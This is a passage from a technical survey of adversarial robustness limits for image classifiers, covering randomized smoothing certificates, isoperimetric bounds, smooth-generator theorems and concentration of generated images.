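The proof uses a companion to the isoperimetric inequality rather than the inequality itself. This companion result is derived from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard tool for telling two distributions apart. Among all sets of a given probability, a half-space gains the least probability when it expands in every direction, but it can gain the most when the Gaussian moves in one direction. Therefore, with σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the largest possible median distance from a noisy copy to an error of f is 0.23, and no change to the photograph within that same distance can alter the answer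 of g.

Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet with colour values between 0 and 1. Certified accuracy is the share of test photographs that g labels correctly with a guarantee that no change within the given distance alters the label.

| Guaranteed ℓ2 distance | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
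| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

So for about half of the photographs, no adversarial example exists within a distance of 0.5, even though g makes errors on a third of all photographs. This is direct evidence that errors need not lie very close to most photographs. But 0.5 is small compared with the ℓ2 change of 12.2 from shifting every colour value by 8/255.

The guarantee is also statistical, because p has to be estimated from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph, which took 110 seconds, and accepted a 0.1% chance that a guarantee was wrong. Even if all the copies receive the same label, a sample of that size is too small to guarantee a distance much above 4σ. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops networks whose guarantees don't rely on random sampling, treats both the computing time and the remaining chance of error as serious obstacles to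 security-critical uses.

Sutton and colleagues object that the number of random samples needed to find a nearby error can grow exponentially with the dimension. That is a good reason not to test f with noise, but the guarantee is for g, and a region that noise almost never reaches has almost no effect on g's vote.

Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) showed in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that the guarantee can fail when a system leaves some noisy copies out of the vote, such as those on which f is unsure. If a system discards nine copies in ten and one label wins 90% of the rest, that label has only 9% of all the copies, so putting 90% into the formula can guarantee too large a distance. In a one-dimensional example with σ = 1, the formula gives a distance of 0.19, but the answer changes at 0.1. Counting the discarded copies in the total restores a valid guarantee,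 which in this example is exactly 0.1.

### Limits in high dimension

The guaranteed ℓ2 distance doesn't depend on n, but an ℓ∞ change of size ε can have an ℓ2 size of up to ε√n. The guaranteed distance must be at least that large to cover all such changes. For ε = 8/255 and p = 99%, this requires noise with σ = 0.75 at 32 by 32 pixels and σ = 5.2 at 224 by 224, although the colour values range only from 0 to 1.

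Other kinds of noise help little. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the noise is independent and identically distributed across coordinates, the largest ℓp distance one can guarantee shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^(1/2 − 1/p) for every p > 2, which is 1/√n for ℓ∞. The proof uses a classifier that adds up all the colour values. Noise typically changes the sum by about σ√n, while an attacker who shifts every value by ε changes it by nε, so a shift of a few times σ/√n is enough to change the answer. With two classes and a top probability of 99%, no such noise can guarantee more than 7.1σ/√n, about three times what Gaussian noise achieves.

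In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved, without assuming independence, that any noise distribution that guarantees ℓ∞ robustness for every base classifier must have a variance of order nε² in 99% of the pixels. They concluded that the noise would eventually obscure the image. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) derives similar limits from the difficulty of representing ℓ∞ distances as differences between probability distributions.

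However, Cohen and colleagues point out that more pixels can also make a picture easier to recognise through noise, so high-resolution pictures tolerate a larger σ. Averaging each 7-by-7 block of a 224-by-224 picture produces a 32-by-32 picture and reduces the noise from σ = 5.2 to about 0.75, the level required for the small picture. So if the small version is enough to recognise the object, the ℓ∞ limit does not get worse as resolution rises. The limit is severe even at the small size, since one of the CIFAR-10 networks that Ford and colleagues trained on noise reached an accuracy of only 62% at σ = 0.25.

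For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, a 2021 bound by Wu and colleagues limits the guaranteed ℓ2 distance to roughly 5σ in every dimension. As *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) presents it, the bound has a factor of 1/√n, which appears to extend the problem to ℓ2. But the bound also contains a typical norm of the noise, which grows like √n and cancels that factor.

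### Attempts to get around the limits

These limits apply to guarantees that use only the probabilities of the top answers. More information about f can support a larger distance. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measures f's accuracy under a second noise distribution, restricted to noise with a small norm. If f makes no errors on that noise and n is large enough, the method guarantees an ℓ2 distance of at least 0.02σ√n. This is 7.8σ for a 224-by-224 picture and corresponds to an ℓ∞ distance of 0.02σ for every such n. *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) extends the result to a wider family of noise distributions.

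The condition is strict. The classifier that is wrong only when the noise has an unusually large norm meets it, but one with a flat boundary at 2.33σ does not, because some noise with a small norm also crosses the boundary. Li and colleagues found that an ImageNet network seemed to meet the condition for a significant share of photographs, but sampling cannot show whether errors are absent or just very rare. With 100,000 samples, their method guaranteed consistently larger distances than standard smoothing on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

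In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) used a different kind of information, a limit on how quickly the base classifier's scores can change. This gives a larger guaranteed distance, and they argue that it helps explain why smoothed classifiers resist attacks better than their guarantees imply.

Another restriction was the choice of σ. A large σ supports guarantees at large distances but lowers accuracy at small ones, so ideally each picture would have its own σ. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) showed that this becomes difficult in high dimensions, where even a slight difference in σ makes two noise distributions easy to tell apart. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, avoided the problem by requiring σ to be constant only within the guaranteed distance of each picture.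 One smoothed classifier chooses σ and guarantees that nearby pictures get the same σ, and a second one labels the picture. On ImageNet, this improved certified accuracy by 8.6% at a distance of 0.5 and 17.1% at 1.0, relative to earlier methods, but it doesn't remove the 1/√n factor for ℓ∞.

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) adds noise only along directions in which similar data vary. At high noise levels, the certified accuracy of ordinary smoothing fell towards 45%, while the new method's stayed substantially higher. But ordinary smoothing protects against every change up to a given ℓ2 size, while the new guarantee covers only changes that stay within the chosen directions and inside an ellipsoid.

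## What limit follows if images come from a smooth generator?

Gaussian noise describes only the neighbourhood of one photograph. If images come from a smooth generator, which maps nearby Gaussian latent vectors to similar pictures, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality can be applied to a whole collection of them. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) made this assumption and derived a limit on the robustness of every classifier, including perfect ones. Dohmatob's transportation-cost theorem also covers such images, but only for classifiers that make errors.

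### From latent vectors to images

The latent vector z consists of d independent draws from a standard Gaussian, and the generator g turns it into an image g(z). The theorem assumes that there is an increasing function ω, known as a modulus of continuity, with

‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ ω(‖z − z′‖) for all latent vectors z and z′.

Moving the latent vector by t therefore changes the image by at most ω(t). If g has Lipschitz constant L, then ω(t) = Lt. The condition also allows generators with jumps, but the theorem is then weaker. If an arbitrarily small latent step can move the image to another cluster at distance 10, then ω(t) is at least 10 for every t > 0, and the theorem gives no information about changes smaller than 10.

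An image's in-distribution robustness is the size of the smallest in-distribution perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction. Its unconstrained robustness is the size of the smallest perturbation of any kind that changes the prediction, so it is never larger than the in-distribution robustness. Both use the prediction-change definition, so the theorem does not involve true labels.

The proof moves the problem into latent space. For each label i, let Bᵢ be the set of latent vectors whose images receive that label, and let pᵢ be its probability. All other latent vectors together have probability 1 − pᵢ, which equals Φ(aᵢ) for aᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ). By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, expanding this set by t raises its probability to at least Φ(aᵢ + t). Everything the set gains lies in Bᵢ, so latent vectors in Bᵢ that are within t of a different label have probability at least Φ(aᵢ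 + t) − Φ(aᵢ). A step of length t or less takes each of them to a different label and changes the image by at most ω(t). Summing over the labels shows that the share of images with an in-distribution robustness of at most ω(t) is at least

Σᵢ [Φ(aᵢ + t) − Φ(aᵢ)].

If no label covers more than half of the images, this sum is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−t²/2).

### The Lipschitz case

At t = 2 the simplified formula gives 83%, so with a Lipschitz generator and balanced classes, at least 80% of images have an in-distribution perturbation of size at most 2L that changes the classifier's answer. The exact sum gives a higher percentage, especially when there are many classes, because the latent space then contains more boundaries between classes.

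| Change of at most | Simplified formula | 2 equal classes | 10 equal classes | 1,000 equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5L | no guarantee | 38% | 63% | 83% |
| L | 24% | 68% | 89% | 98% |
| 2L | 83% | 95% | 99.5% | 99.98% |

To judge whether 2L is small, Fawzi and colleagues rescaled the images so that their average norm equals that of the latent vectors, about √d. If L is well below √d after rescaling, most images can be given a different label by a change that is small relative to their norm. With d = 100 and L = 1, 2L is about a fifth of the average norm.

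The latent dimension alone does not determine the limit, however. Suppose a generator has 100 latent numbers, and someone adds 9,900 more that do not affect the images. Then √d rises from 10 to 100, but the rescaled L also rises tenfold, so their ratio does not change. A reviewer of the paper for NeurIPS (2018) also noted that enlarging the generated images increases L in proportion. The useful quantity is the ratio of L to the typical norm of an image.

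For two classes, the limit is exact if a flat boundary through latent space separates them and every latent step of length t changes the image by exactly ω(t). With three or more classes, it can't be exact, because every Bᵢ would have to be a half-space and at most two half-spaces can fit without overlapping. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that classifiers' boundaries should be as flat as possible in latent space, even if they look very complicated in image space.

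A checkerboard example shows how complicated boundaries put more latent vectors close to another label. It divides latent space into cubes with sides of length 1 and gives neighbouring cubes different labels. With d = 100, at least 99% of latent vectors are within 0.05 of the other label, compared with 4% for two halves separated by a flat boundary.

### Changes that leave the generator's range

Ordinary attacks can move an image outside the generator's range, so a classifier's unconstrained robustness may be far lower than its in-distribution robustness, which counts only perturbations that stay within that range. Fawzi and colleagues proved that any classifier f can be modified to limit this gap. The modified classifier finds the generated image nearest to its input and returns f's answer for that image. It agrees with f on generated images, and its unconstrained robustness is at least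 half of f's in-distribution robustness.

To see why, suppose an attacker changes a generated image x into x′, and let y be the generated image nearest to x′. Since x is also a generated image, y is at least as close to x′ as x is, so the distance from x to y is at most twice the distance from x to x′. If the new classifier's answer has changed, f labels x and y differently. Then y is at least the in-distribution robustness away from x, so x′ is at least half that far from x. A limit that holds for every classifier can therefore be at most a factor of two lower for unconstrained changes than for in-distribution ones.

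*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reports that ordinary adversarial examples almost always fall outside the set of realistic images, and that adversarial examples within this set are significantly harder to find. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied the difference between these two kinds of example with a generator they wrote themselves. It draws curves, and the network has to decide whether a curve crosses itself. A program can compute the correct answer for every latent vector, so the possible images and their labels are known exactly.

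After training on 66 million curves, the network labelled 98.75% of new ones correctly. The most effective attack in latent space reduced this to 94.8%, and a hard-to-see attack on the pixels reduced it to 12.86%. The sizes of the two attacks are not directly comparable, since one is measured in latent space and the other in pixels. But larger latent steps did not help the attacker, because they changed the correct label more often and could also make a curve easier to classify.

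The latent attack's successes were also mostly difficult cases. They were closer to the true boundary than typical curves, and many looked ambiguous to people, whereas the pixel attack worked on almost any curve. The theorem limits in-distribution robustness, so it can't explain why the pixel attack worked so much better.

In principle, replacing an input with the nearest generated image should close most of this gap. Defense-GAN does this with a generative adversarial network. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found adversarial examples within the generator's range, and exact projection onto that range gives no protection against them. In practice, Defense-GAN often altered these examples because its search did not fully reach the nearest generated image, and the paper describes a separate attack that accounts for this search.

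Newer defences use diffusion models, generators that turn noise into a picture through many small steps. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) traces how the estimated accuracy of one such defence on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures fell. The defence's developers reported 70.64%. Two later evaluations put it at about 46%, and a third, which controlled for the model's random choices, put it at 16.8%.

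The distance measurements show that these models do not act as the theorem's exact projection, which could at most double an attacked picture's distance from the original. On CIFAR-10, the usual diffusion process increased the average ℓ2 distance from 1.08 to 3.64, and a version without randomness increased it to 2.81. The factor-of-two guarantee therefore does not apply to this kind of defence.

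### Shared perturbations and imperfect generators

Attackers often develop a change against one network and use it on another. Fawzi and colleagues showed that two accurate classifiers must have some successful changes in common. Suppose they disagree on at most a share δ of generated images, and no label of either covers more than 1/2 − δ. Then the share of images for which a single change of size at most ω(t) alters both answers is at least

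1 − √(π/2) · exp(−t²/2) − 2δ.

The proof expands the set of latent vectors that neither classifier labels i. This set still has a probability of at least one half, so almost every latent vector that both classifiers label i is close to it. If the classifiers disagree on 5% of images, a change of at most 2L fools both on at least 73% of images.

An attack on the first network may still fail on the second, since the attacker may find a different change that affects only the first. *TRS* (2021) gives upper and lower bounds on how well attacks transfer between two accurate models. These depend on properties of the models themselves, and the paper uses the bounds to train groups of networks that share fewer weaknesses.

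A further theorem allows for generators that only approximate the real images. It measures the error by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn the generated distribution into the real one. If this distance is at most δ and the generator has Lipschitz constant L, the average unconstrained robustness on real images is at most

L · Σᵢ [φ(aᵢ) − aᵢ(1 − Φ(aᵢ))] + δ,

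where φ is the density of the standard bell curve. The sum is 0.80 for two equal classes, 0.47 for ten and 0.28 for a thousand.

The proof pairs each real image with a generated one so that the average distance within pairs is δ. If the classifier labels the two images in a pair differently, the attacker can use the generated image as the changed version of the real one. Otherwise, the attacker goes from the real image to the generated one, then to the nearest image with a different label.

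The extra δ can make the limit uninformative. If real photographs were at an average ℓ2 distance of 3 from their generated partners, the limit would be above 3 however smooth the generator was. Attacks on CIFAR-10 often use an ℓ2 size of only 0.5. Fawzi and colleagues did not measure the distance between real photographs and their generated partners for the generators in their experiments.

*Robust in Practice* (Liao, Convy and colleagues, 2020) extended the smooth-generator approach to quantum classifiers, which label the state of a set of quantum bits. For states drawn uniformly at random, the largest achievable robustness halves with every added bit. For states that encode smoothly generated pictures, it falls only as the inverse square root of the number of bits. Going from 10 bits to 20 therefore reduces it about 1,000-fold for random states but only 1.4-fold for the encoded pictures,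 which shows how strongly such limits depend on the assumed distribution.

### The limit for house numbers and small photographs

Fawzi and colleagues calculated the limit for DCGAN, a generative adversarial network with 100 latent numbers. They trained one copy on SVHN, a collection of house-number images, and another on CIFAR-10. For each classifier, they searched for the smallest changes that altered the label. The table gives the distance within which a quarter of images change label, as a share of the average image norm. The "latent" column gives the size of the step in latent space relative to the norm of a latent vector.

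| Images | Classifier | Error rate | Latent | In-distribution | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Limit for any classifier | – | 1.6% | 36% | 36% |
| House numbers | LeNet, two layers | 11% | 0.61% | 3.3% | 0.39% |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.61% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| House numbers | ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.66% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Limit for any classifier | – | 1.6% | 10% | 10% |
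| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 5.5% | 0.25% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.30% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 0.36% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

For a quarter of the CIFAR-10-like images, then, any classifier can be fooled by a change of at most 10% of the norm. Fooling the adversarially trained network took a change of 0.83% when the change had to stay in-distribution and 0.20% when it was unconstrained. The limit was 12 times the first figure and 50 times the second. Projecting each input onto the nearest generated image would guarantee that fooling this network takes an unconstrained change of at least 0.41%. The same step would raise the ordinary Wide ResNet's unconstrained figure from 0.020% to at least 0.29%.

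The limit is loose for two reasons. First, networks do not have the flat latent boundaries that would make them as robust as possible. For the adversarially trained network, this accounts for a factor of about 4 (1.6% versus 0.36% in latent space). Second, the calculation assumes that the generator stretches a latent step by nearly the largest possible amount, but the step that changes the label may be in a direction that changes the image much less. This accounts for the remaining factor of about 3. On house numbers, the second factor is larger. A loose limit can't show how much more robust classifiers could become, because the best achievable robustness may be far below it.

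The percentages are also estimates. Fawzi and colleagues allowed the smoothness condition to fail for some latent vectors and added the probability of those exceptions to the chance that the bound fails. They estimated the stretching at 100 random latent vectors, using gradient steps to look for the largest change in the image. If this search misses the largest change, the calculated limit is too low. In *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models*, Jordan and Dimakis (2021) developed a method that proves an upper bound on a generator's Lipschitz constant and applied it to DCGAN-type generators for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Using this upper bound would make the limit certain, but the limit would be at least as high as the one calculated from the true constant.

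Networks have become much more robust since 2018. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary networks, lists one that labels 87.28% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and have a root-mean-square of about 0.5, the norm of such a picture is about 28, and the attack size is 1.8% of it. The network therefore withstands a change of 1.8% on most of these pictures, compared with 0.20% for the 2018 network. The comparison is rough because the older figure comes from generated pictures. The limit of 10%, or 2.8 in ℓ2 distance, is still more than five times the attack size.

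### Images between classes

The NeurIPS reviewer's more basic objection was that a smooth generator of faces has to produce faces partway between those of two people, or between a man and a woman. These faces are ambiguous even to a human, and a small change can move them into either class. The theorem counts all of them, although they may not exist in the distribution of real faces. The reviewer concluded that the limit describes an overlap between classes and might have nothing to do with the weakness of neural networks on real images.

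The objection has merit because a continuous generator can't leave a gap between classes. Any path through latent space from a cat to a dog produces a continuous series of images, and the label has to change somewhere along it. But real classes appear to be separate, at least in the samples that Yang and colleagues measured.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) avoided the problem in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* by giving each class its own generator, which lets the classes lie arbitrarily far apart. Every image from one generator then has the same true label, so they switched to the error-region definition and assumed an error rate greater than zero.

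Let class i make up a share pᵢ of the images, and let αᵢ be the classifier's error rate on it. Suppose that, except for a share δ of latent vectors, no latent step of length up to r changes an image from this class by more than Lᵢ times the length of the step. If ε is at most r times Lᵢ for every class, then

adversarial risk ≥ Σᵢ pᵢ · Φ(Φ⁻¹(αᵢ) + ε/Lᵢ) − δ.

The proof applies the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to the errors of each class separately. A latent step of length ε/Lᵢ changes the image by at most ε, so the image generated from any latent vector within that distance of an error has an adversarial example. Exceptions to this weaken the resulting limit by at most δ.

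The bound depends on how the errors are divided among the classes. With ten equally common classes, a total error rate of 5% and ε/Lᵢ = 1, the adversarial risk is at least 26% if every class has an error rate of 5%. If all the errors fall in one class, half of that class is misclassified and the bound drops to 8.4%. A classifier that gets one entire class wrong and the others right has an error rate of 10%, and the theorem's lower bound on its adversarial risk is also 10%.

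### How far networks fall short of the conditional limit

Zhang and colleagues trained a conditional generator on MNIST digits and used an existing one, BigGAN, for ten classes of ImageNet photographs, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. They then trained robust networks on the generated pictures and attacked the networks. To calculate the limit, they assumed an error rate of 1.5% on digits and 15% on photographs, close to that of the most accurate robust network in each case. The table compares the limit with the best accuracy any of the networks achieved under ℓ2 attacks.

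| Generated pictures | ε | Limit for any such classifier | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Digits | 2 | 97.8% | 83.5% |
| Digits | 3 | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet classes | 1 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| ImageNet classes | 2 | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| ImageNet classes | 3 | 80.0% | 27.8% |

These limits are for the version of the theorem in which every class has at least the stated error rate. If the errors on photographs could instead fill one class and half of another, the limit at ε = 3 would rise from 80% to about 84%, slightly widening the gap.

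Errors in the Lipschitz constants bias the result in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues estimated the constants by trying 2,000 random steps from each of 1,000 latent vectors, and they acknowledge that this underestimates them. In a high-dimensional latent space, random steps rarely point in the direction of greatest stretching. For a linear generator that has 100 latent numbers and stretches only one direction, the procedure would return slightly less than half of the true constant. A larger constant would raise the limit and leave networks even further below it.

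A generator without separate classes had an estimated constant of 27 on MNIST, while the constants for the digits from 0 to 4 were between about 8 and 10. Zhang and colleagues reported that the 2018 limit is vacuous with a constant of 27 when ε is below 3. This is true of the simplified formula, which gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 18. But the exact sum for ten equal classes implies that at least 18% of the images change label within a distance of 3, so at most 82% can be robust. This is stricter than the conditional limit of 97.2%, even though the generator is less smooth. Unlike the conditional limit, it counts images between digits, including those on which a label change is correct.

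An upper limit may be loose, so Zhang and colleagues also looked for a lower limit. A hypothetical classifier could make the same errors as a trained network on generated images and classify everything else correctly. Under the error-region definition, its adversarial risk would equal the network's in-distribution risk. For any trained network with a sufficient error rate, some classifier could therefore be as robust to unconstrained changes as the network is to in-distribution ones.

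In the tests, in-distribution robustness was much higher than unconstrained robustness and closer to the upper limit, especially on the ImageNet classes. This is better evidence than the upper limit alone that the networks were far from the best possible. But measuring in-distribution robustness requires a difficult search. The attacker must adjust the latent vector while keeping the generated image within ε of the original, and the result depends on the starting point and on how the search weighs distance against success. If the search misses errors, the robustness estimate will be too high.

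The results from Zhang and colleagues are evidence that smoothness within each class does not explain the weakness of robust networks on these generated pictures. Their broader conclusion, that claims of inevitability "do not apply to real image distributions", goes further than the results support, because real photographs may have structure that the generators miss.

### A dilemma about human vision

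The 2018 theorem holds for every classifier, including people. If natural images come from a smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space, small changes must therefore be able to alter people's answers to any question that sorts the images into classes. Fawzi and colleagues reasoned that if human vision is robust to all small changes, which they take as a premise, natural images can't have such a generator. They suggested that accurate models of images should therefore have few latent dimensions or be non-smooth, and they gave conditional generators as an example of non-smooth models.

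By the exact formula, with 1,000 equally common labels, half of the images are within 0.20L of an image with a different label. If people's labels for at least half of all images stay the same under every change of up to 10% of the typical image norm, L must be at least half of that norm. When images are rescaled to a typical norm of √d, where d is the number of latent numbers, L must be at least 5 for d = 100 and at least 50 for d = 10,000. Fawzi and colleagues found no contradiction with human robustness for the generators of the time with d = 100, because the upper limits on robustness were still large, but they expected that higher dimensions might produce one.

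A generator can also meet this requirement while being both high-dimensional and smooth in the everyday sense. The earlier Gaussian model of small pictures, with shared brightness and independent noise, is a linear generator with 3,073 latent numbers. Its Lipschitz constant is 11.1, more than a third of the typical norm of 30. For half of all pictures, flipping the output of a classifier that separates light pictures from dark ones takes an ℓ2 change of at least 7.5, a quarter of the norm. The dilemma doesn't apply to this generator because one latent direction has a far greater effect than the others. Whether the generators of real images are smooth in the stricter sense has to be measured.

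If people's answers define the correct labels, people cannot be fooled, because a change that alters their answers has produced an image of a different class. For a smooth enough generator, the theorem then implies that most images are close to an image that people would label differently. This is plausible for the reviewer's example of blended faces, but not for a clear photograph of a dog, the kind of image on which adversarial examples seem so strange. Fawzi and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorem limits only the norm of a change, not its visibility.

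## Do natural images satisfy an isoperimetric inequality?

Every collection of photographs satisfies some isoperimetric inequality, because colour values are bounded. The inequality limits robustness only if its constant is small, and the constant depends on how the photographs are spread out.

### The inequality and its constant

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, use a form of the inequality that refers to functions instead of sets. A distribution in n dimensions satisfies c-isoperimetry if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

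P(|f(x) − E f(x)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−nt²/(2cL²)).

So a function that changes slowly has nearly the same value at almost all inputs. For adversarial risk, f is the distance from an input to the classifier's error region, which has L = 1. If the error rate is 1%, the adversarial risk reaches 99% at a distance of at most 6.5√(c/n). For a Gaussian, √(c/n) is the standard deviation σ in the direction of greatest spread, and the exact distance is 4.65σ.

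If no two inputs are more than D apart, the inequality always holds with c = nD². The values of f differ by at most LD, so larger deviations are impossible. For deviations up to LD, the right-hand side is at least 1.21, which is greater than any probability. Photographs therefore satisfy the inequality with this c, as do the two small clusters of dark and bright pictures, but it implies nothing about either.

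Gaussians show how much depends on c. Suppose a Gaussian in n = 3,072 dimensions has equal variance in k directions and none in the others. If we scale it so that the root-mean-square distance from the mean is 1, then σ = 1/√k in each of those k directions, and c = n/k. The table assumes an error rate of 1%.

| Directions k | c | Adversarial risk at ε = 0.1 is at least | ε at which the risk must reach 99% |
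|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 1 | 99.9% | 0.084 |
| 100 | 31 | 9.2% | 0.47 |
| 10 | 307 | 2.2% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3,072 | 1.3% | 4.7 |

Under a Gaussian, no set grows more slowly than a half-space of the same probability, so only the direction of largest variance matters. *Diffusion-based Denoising Beats Vanilla Score Matching in Parameter Estimation* (2026) uses the same fact to calculate a Gaussian's isoperimetric constant from half-spaces alone.

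For a distribution with uneven spread, the counterpart of k is the effective rank, which is the total variance divided by the variance in the widest direction. Ghane, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models*, measured the variances of images that a diffusion model generated for single ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels (n = 12,288). The i-th largest variance fell roughly like 1/i in some classes and as fast as 1/i^1.4 in others. They fitted this pattern to the 1,000 largest variances. If it continued through all 12,288 directions, the effective rank would be between 3 and 10. They also cite a study that found power laws of this kind in real image data sets.

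A Gaussian with an effective rank of 10 has the guarantees in the third row of the table. Other distributions can't do much better, because applying the inequality to a linear function shows that √(c/n) is at least half the standard deviation in the widest direction. With an effective rank of 10 or less, c-isoperimetry therefore can't guarantee a risk of 99% unless ε is about as large as the typical distance between an image and the mean of its class.

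### Concentration from the generator

The main argument that images are concentrated starts from generators. Seddik, Louart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data Behave as...* that a generative adversarial network turns a Gaussian vector into an image. The usual layers, such as convolutions, pooling and batch normalisation, are all Lipschitz, so the whole generator is too. A map with Lipschitz constant L turns standard Gaussian vectors into data that satisfy c-isoperimetry with c = nL², so generated images are concentrated "by design". With a conditional generator, the images in each class are also concentrated.

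L is harder to control, because the constants of successive layers multiply. The developers of BigGAN limited how far each layer could stretch its input to keep training stable. Seddik and colleagues modelled training under such a limit as a random walk of the weights and proved an upper bound on L that grows with the number of layers but not with their width. If all layers have the same width, the learning rate is one divided by that width, and the limit on stretching is 1, the bound grows by a factor of about √2 with each layer, reaching about 32 for 10 layers and 1,024 for 20.

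Seddik and colleagues also compared images with a Gaussian mixture that matched the mean and covariance of each image class. They fed the images to several standard networks and calculated the inner products between the images' internal representations. The spectrum of these inner products closely matched that of the mixture, both for BigGAN's images and for real ImageNet photographs. This is weak evidence of a useful constant, because data from a Gaussian with an effective rank of 3 would pass the same test.

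Diffusion models apply a network many times, which makes L even harder to control. Tam and Dunson (2025) proved in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models* that the outputs of diffusion models are also concentrated, but with a constant that contains the product of the Lipschitz constants of all the steps. If each of 256 steps stretched distances by 5%, this product would be about 270,000.

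Ghane and colleagues tried to avoid this growth. They assumed that the slope of the denoising network is bounded at every step, and that the slope of the whole sampling step is at most 1, each with probability at least 1 − c₁exp(−c₂n). Their theorem states that after T steps the final image x satisfies

P(|f(x) − E f(x)| > s) ≤ 2 exp(−s²/(2L²)) + 2Tc₁exp(−c₂n)

for every function f with Lipschitz constant L. The last term is why they call the property approximate concentration.

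These conditions are too weak for the conclusion. They limit the slope only at the points the sampler visits, so they allow an extremely steep strip that it almost never visits. For example, a step could leave a vector unchanged if its first coordinate is negative and add 1,000 to that coordinate if it is positive, with a smooth transition in a strip of width exp(−n). The slope is 1 except with probability about 0.4exp(−n), but the outputs form two groups about 1,000 apart. The theorem holds if every step is 1-Lipschitz everywhere. Ghane and colleagues assume this in an appendix and say they could not prove it.

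As partial evidence, they report that the norm of the image fell at every sampling step. But a map can reduce norms and still drive nearby points apart. For example, rounding towards zero never increases a number's magnitude, yet it sends 0.99 to 0 and 1.01 to 1. They also observed that the distance between two independent samples shrinks greatly during sampling. This had to happen, because two starting vectors are typically about 12,500 apart, while two images with colour values from −1 to 1 can be at most 222 apart, the distance between an entirely black image and an entirely white one.

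Even if every step were 1-Lipschitz everywhere, the guarantee would be vacuous for these images. The formula assumes starting noise with a standard deviation of 1, but the sampler in the experiments starts with a standard deviation of 80. An error region with a probability of 1% might therefore have to expand by 4.65 × 80 = 372 to cover 99% of the images, which is more than the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one. For the guarantee to be useful, the steps would have to shrink the distances between nearby points considerably.

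### Separated groups of images

Concentration fails most clearly when images fall into separate groups, or modes. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, studied a generator that exactly reproduces an equal mixture of two Gaussian clusters. If the clusters have standard deviation s in every direction and their centres are D apart, the generator's Lipschitz constant must be at least

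s · exp(D²/(8s²)).

A flat cut halfway between the clusters corresponds to a boundary in latent space with half the probability on each side. A thin layer of thickness t beside any such boundary has a probability of at least about 0.4t. Images near the cut are rare, so the generator has to stretch this layer until its images are equally sparse.

If the cluster centres are 6s apart, where s is the standard deviation of each cluster, the constant is at least 90s. The inequality for generated images then guarantees an adversarial risk of 99% only at a distance of about 420s, which is about 70 times the distance between the centres. If the centres are 20s apart, the constant is at least 5 × 10²¹ · s. If the gap between the clusters is completely empty, no finite constant is enough.

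Salmona and colleagues trained three models on one-dimensional data with two clusters, centred at −10 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. A variational autoencoder, which learns its generator together with a network that compresses data into latent vectors, produced many values in the gap between the clusters. A generative adversarial network left the gap empty but lost parts of the clusters. A diffusion model reproduced both clusters. It applies its network many times, so the whole map from noise to data can be very steep even if the network is not.

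On images, the models did worse when the groups were more separate. Salmona and colleagues made thousands of noisy copies of one handwritten 3 and one handwritten 7, and neither the autoencoder nor the generative adversarial network could reproduce them. Both models did better on the real 3s and 7s of MNIST, which were not strongly separated when projected onto the line between the average 3 and the average 7.

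A bound on the largest slope leaves open whether a generator without a global Lipschitz constant could avoid the problem. Tam, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Gradient Barriers in Pushforward Deep Generative Models*, assumed only that the generator is Lipschitz in the neighbourhood of each point. Suppose that two regions of image space are Δ apart and each contains at least a share b of the generated images. They proved that the latent vectors whose images fall in the gap contribute at least

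Δ · φ(Φ⁻¹(b))

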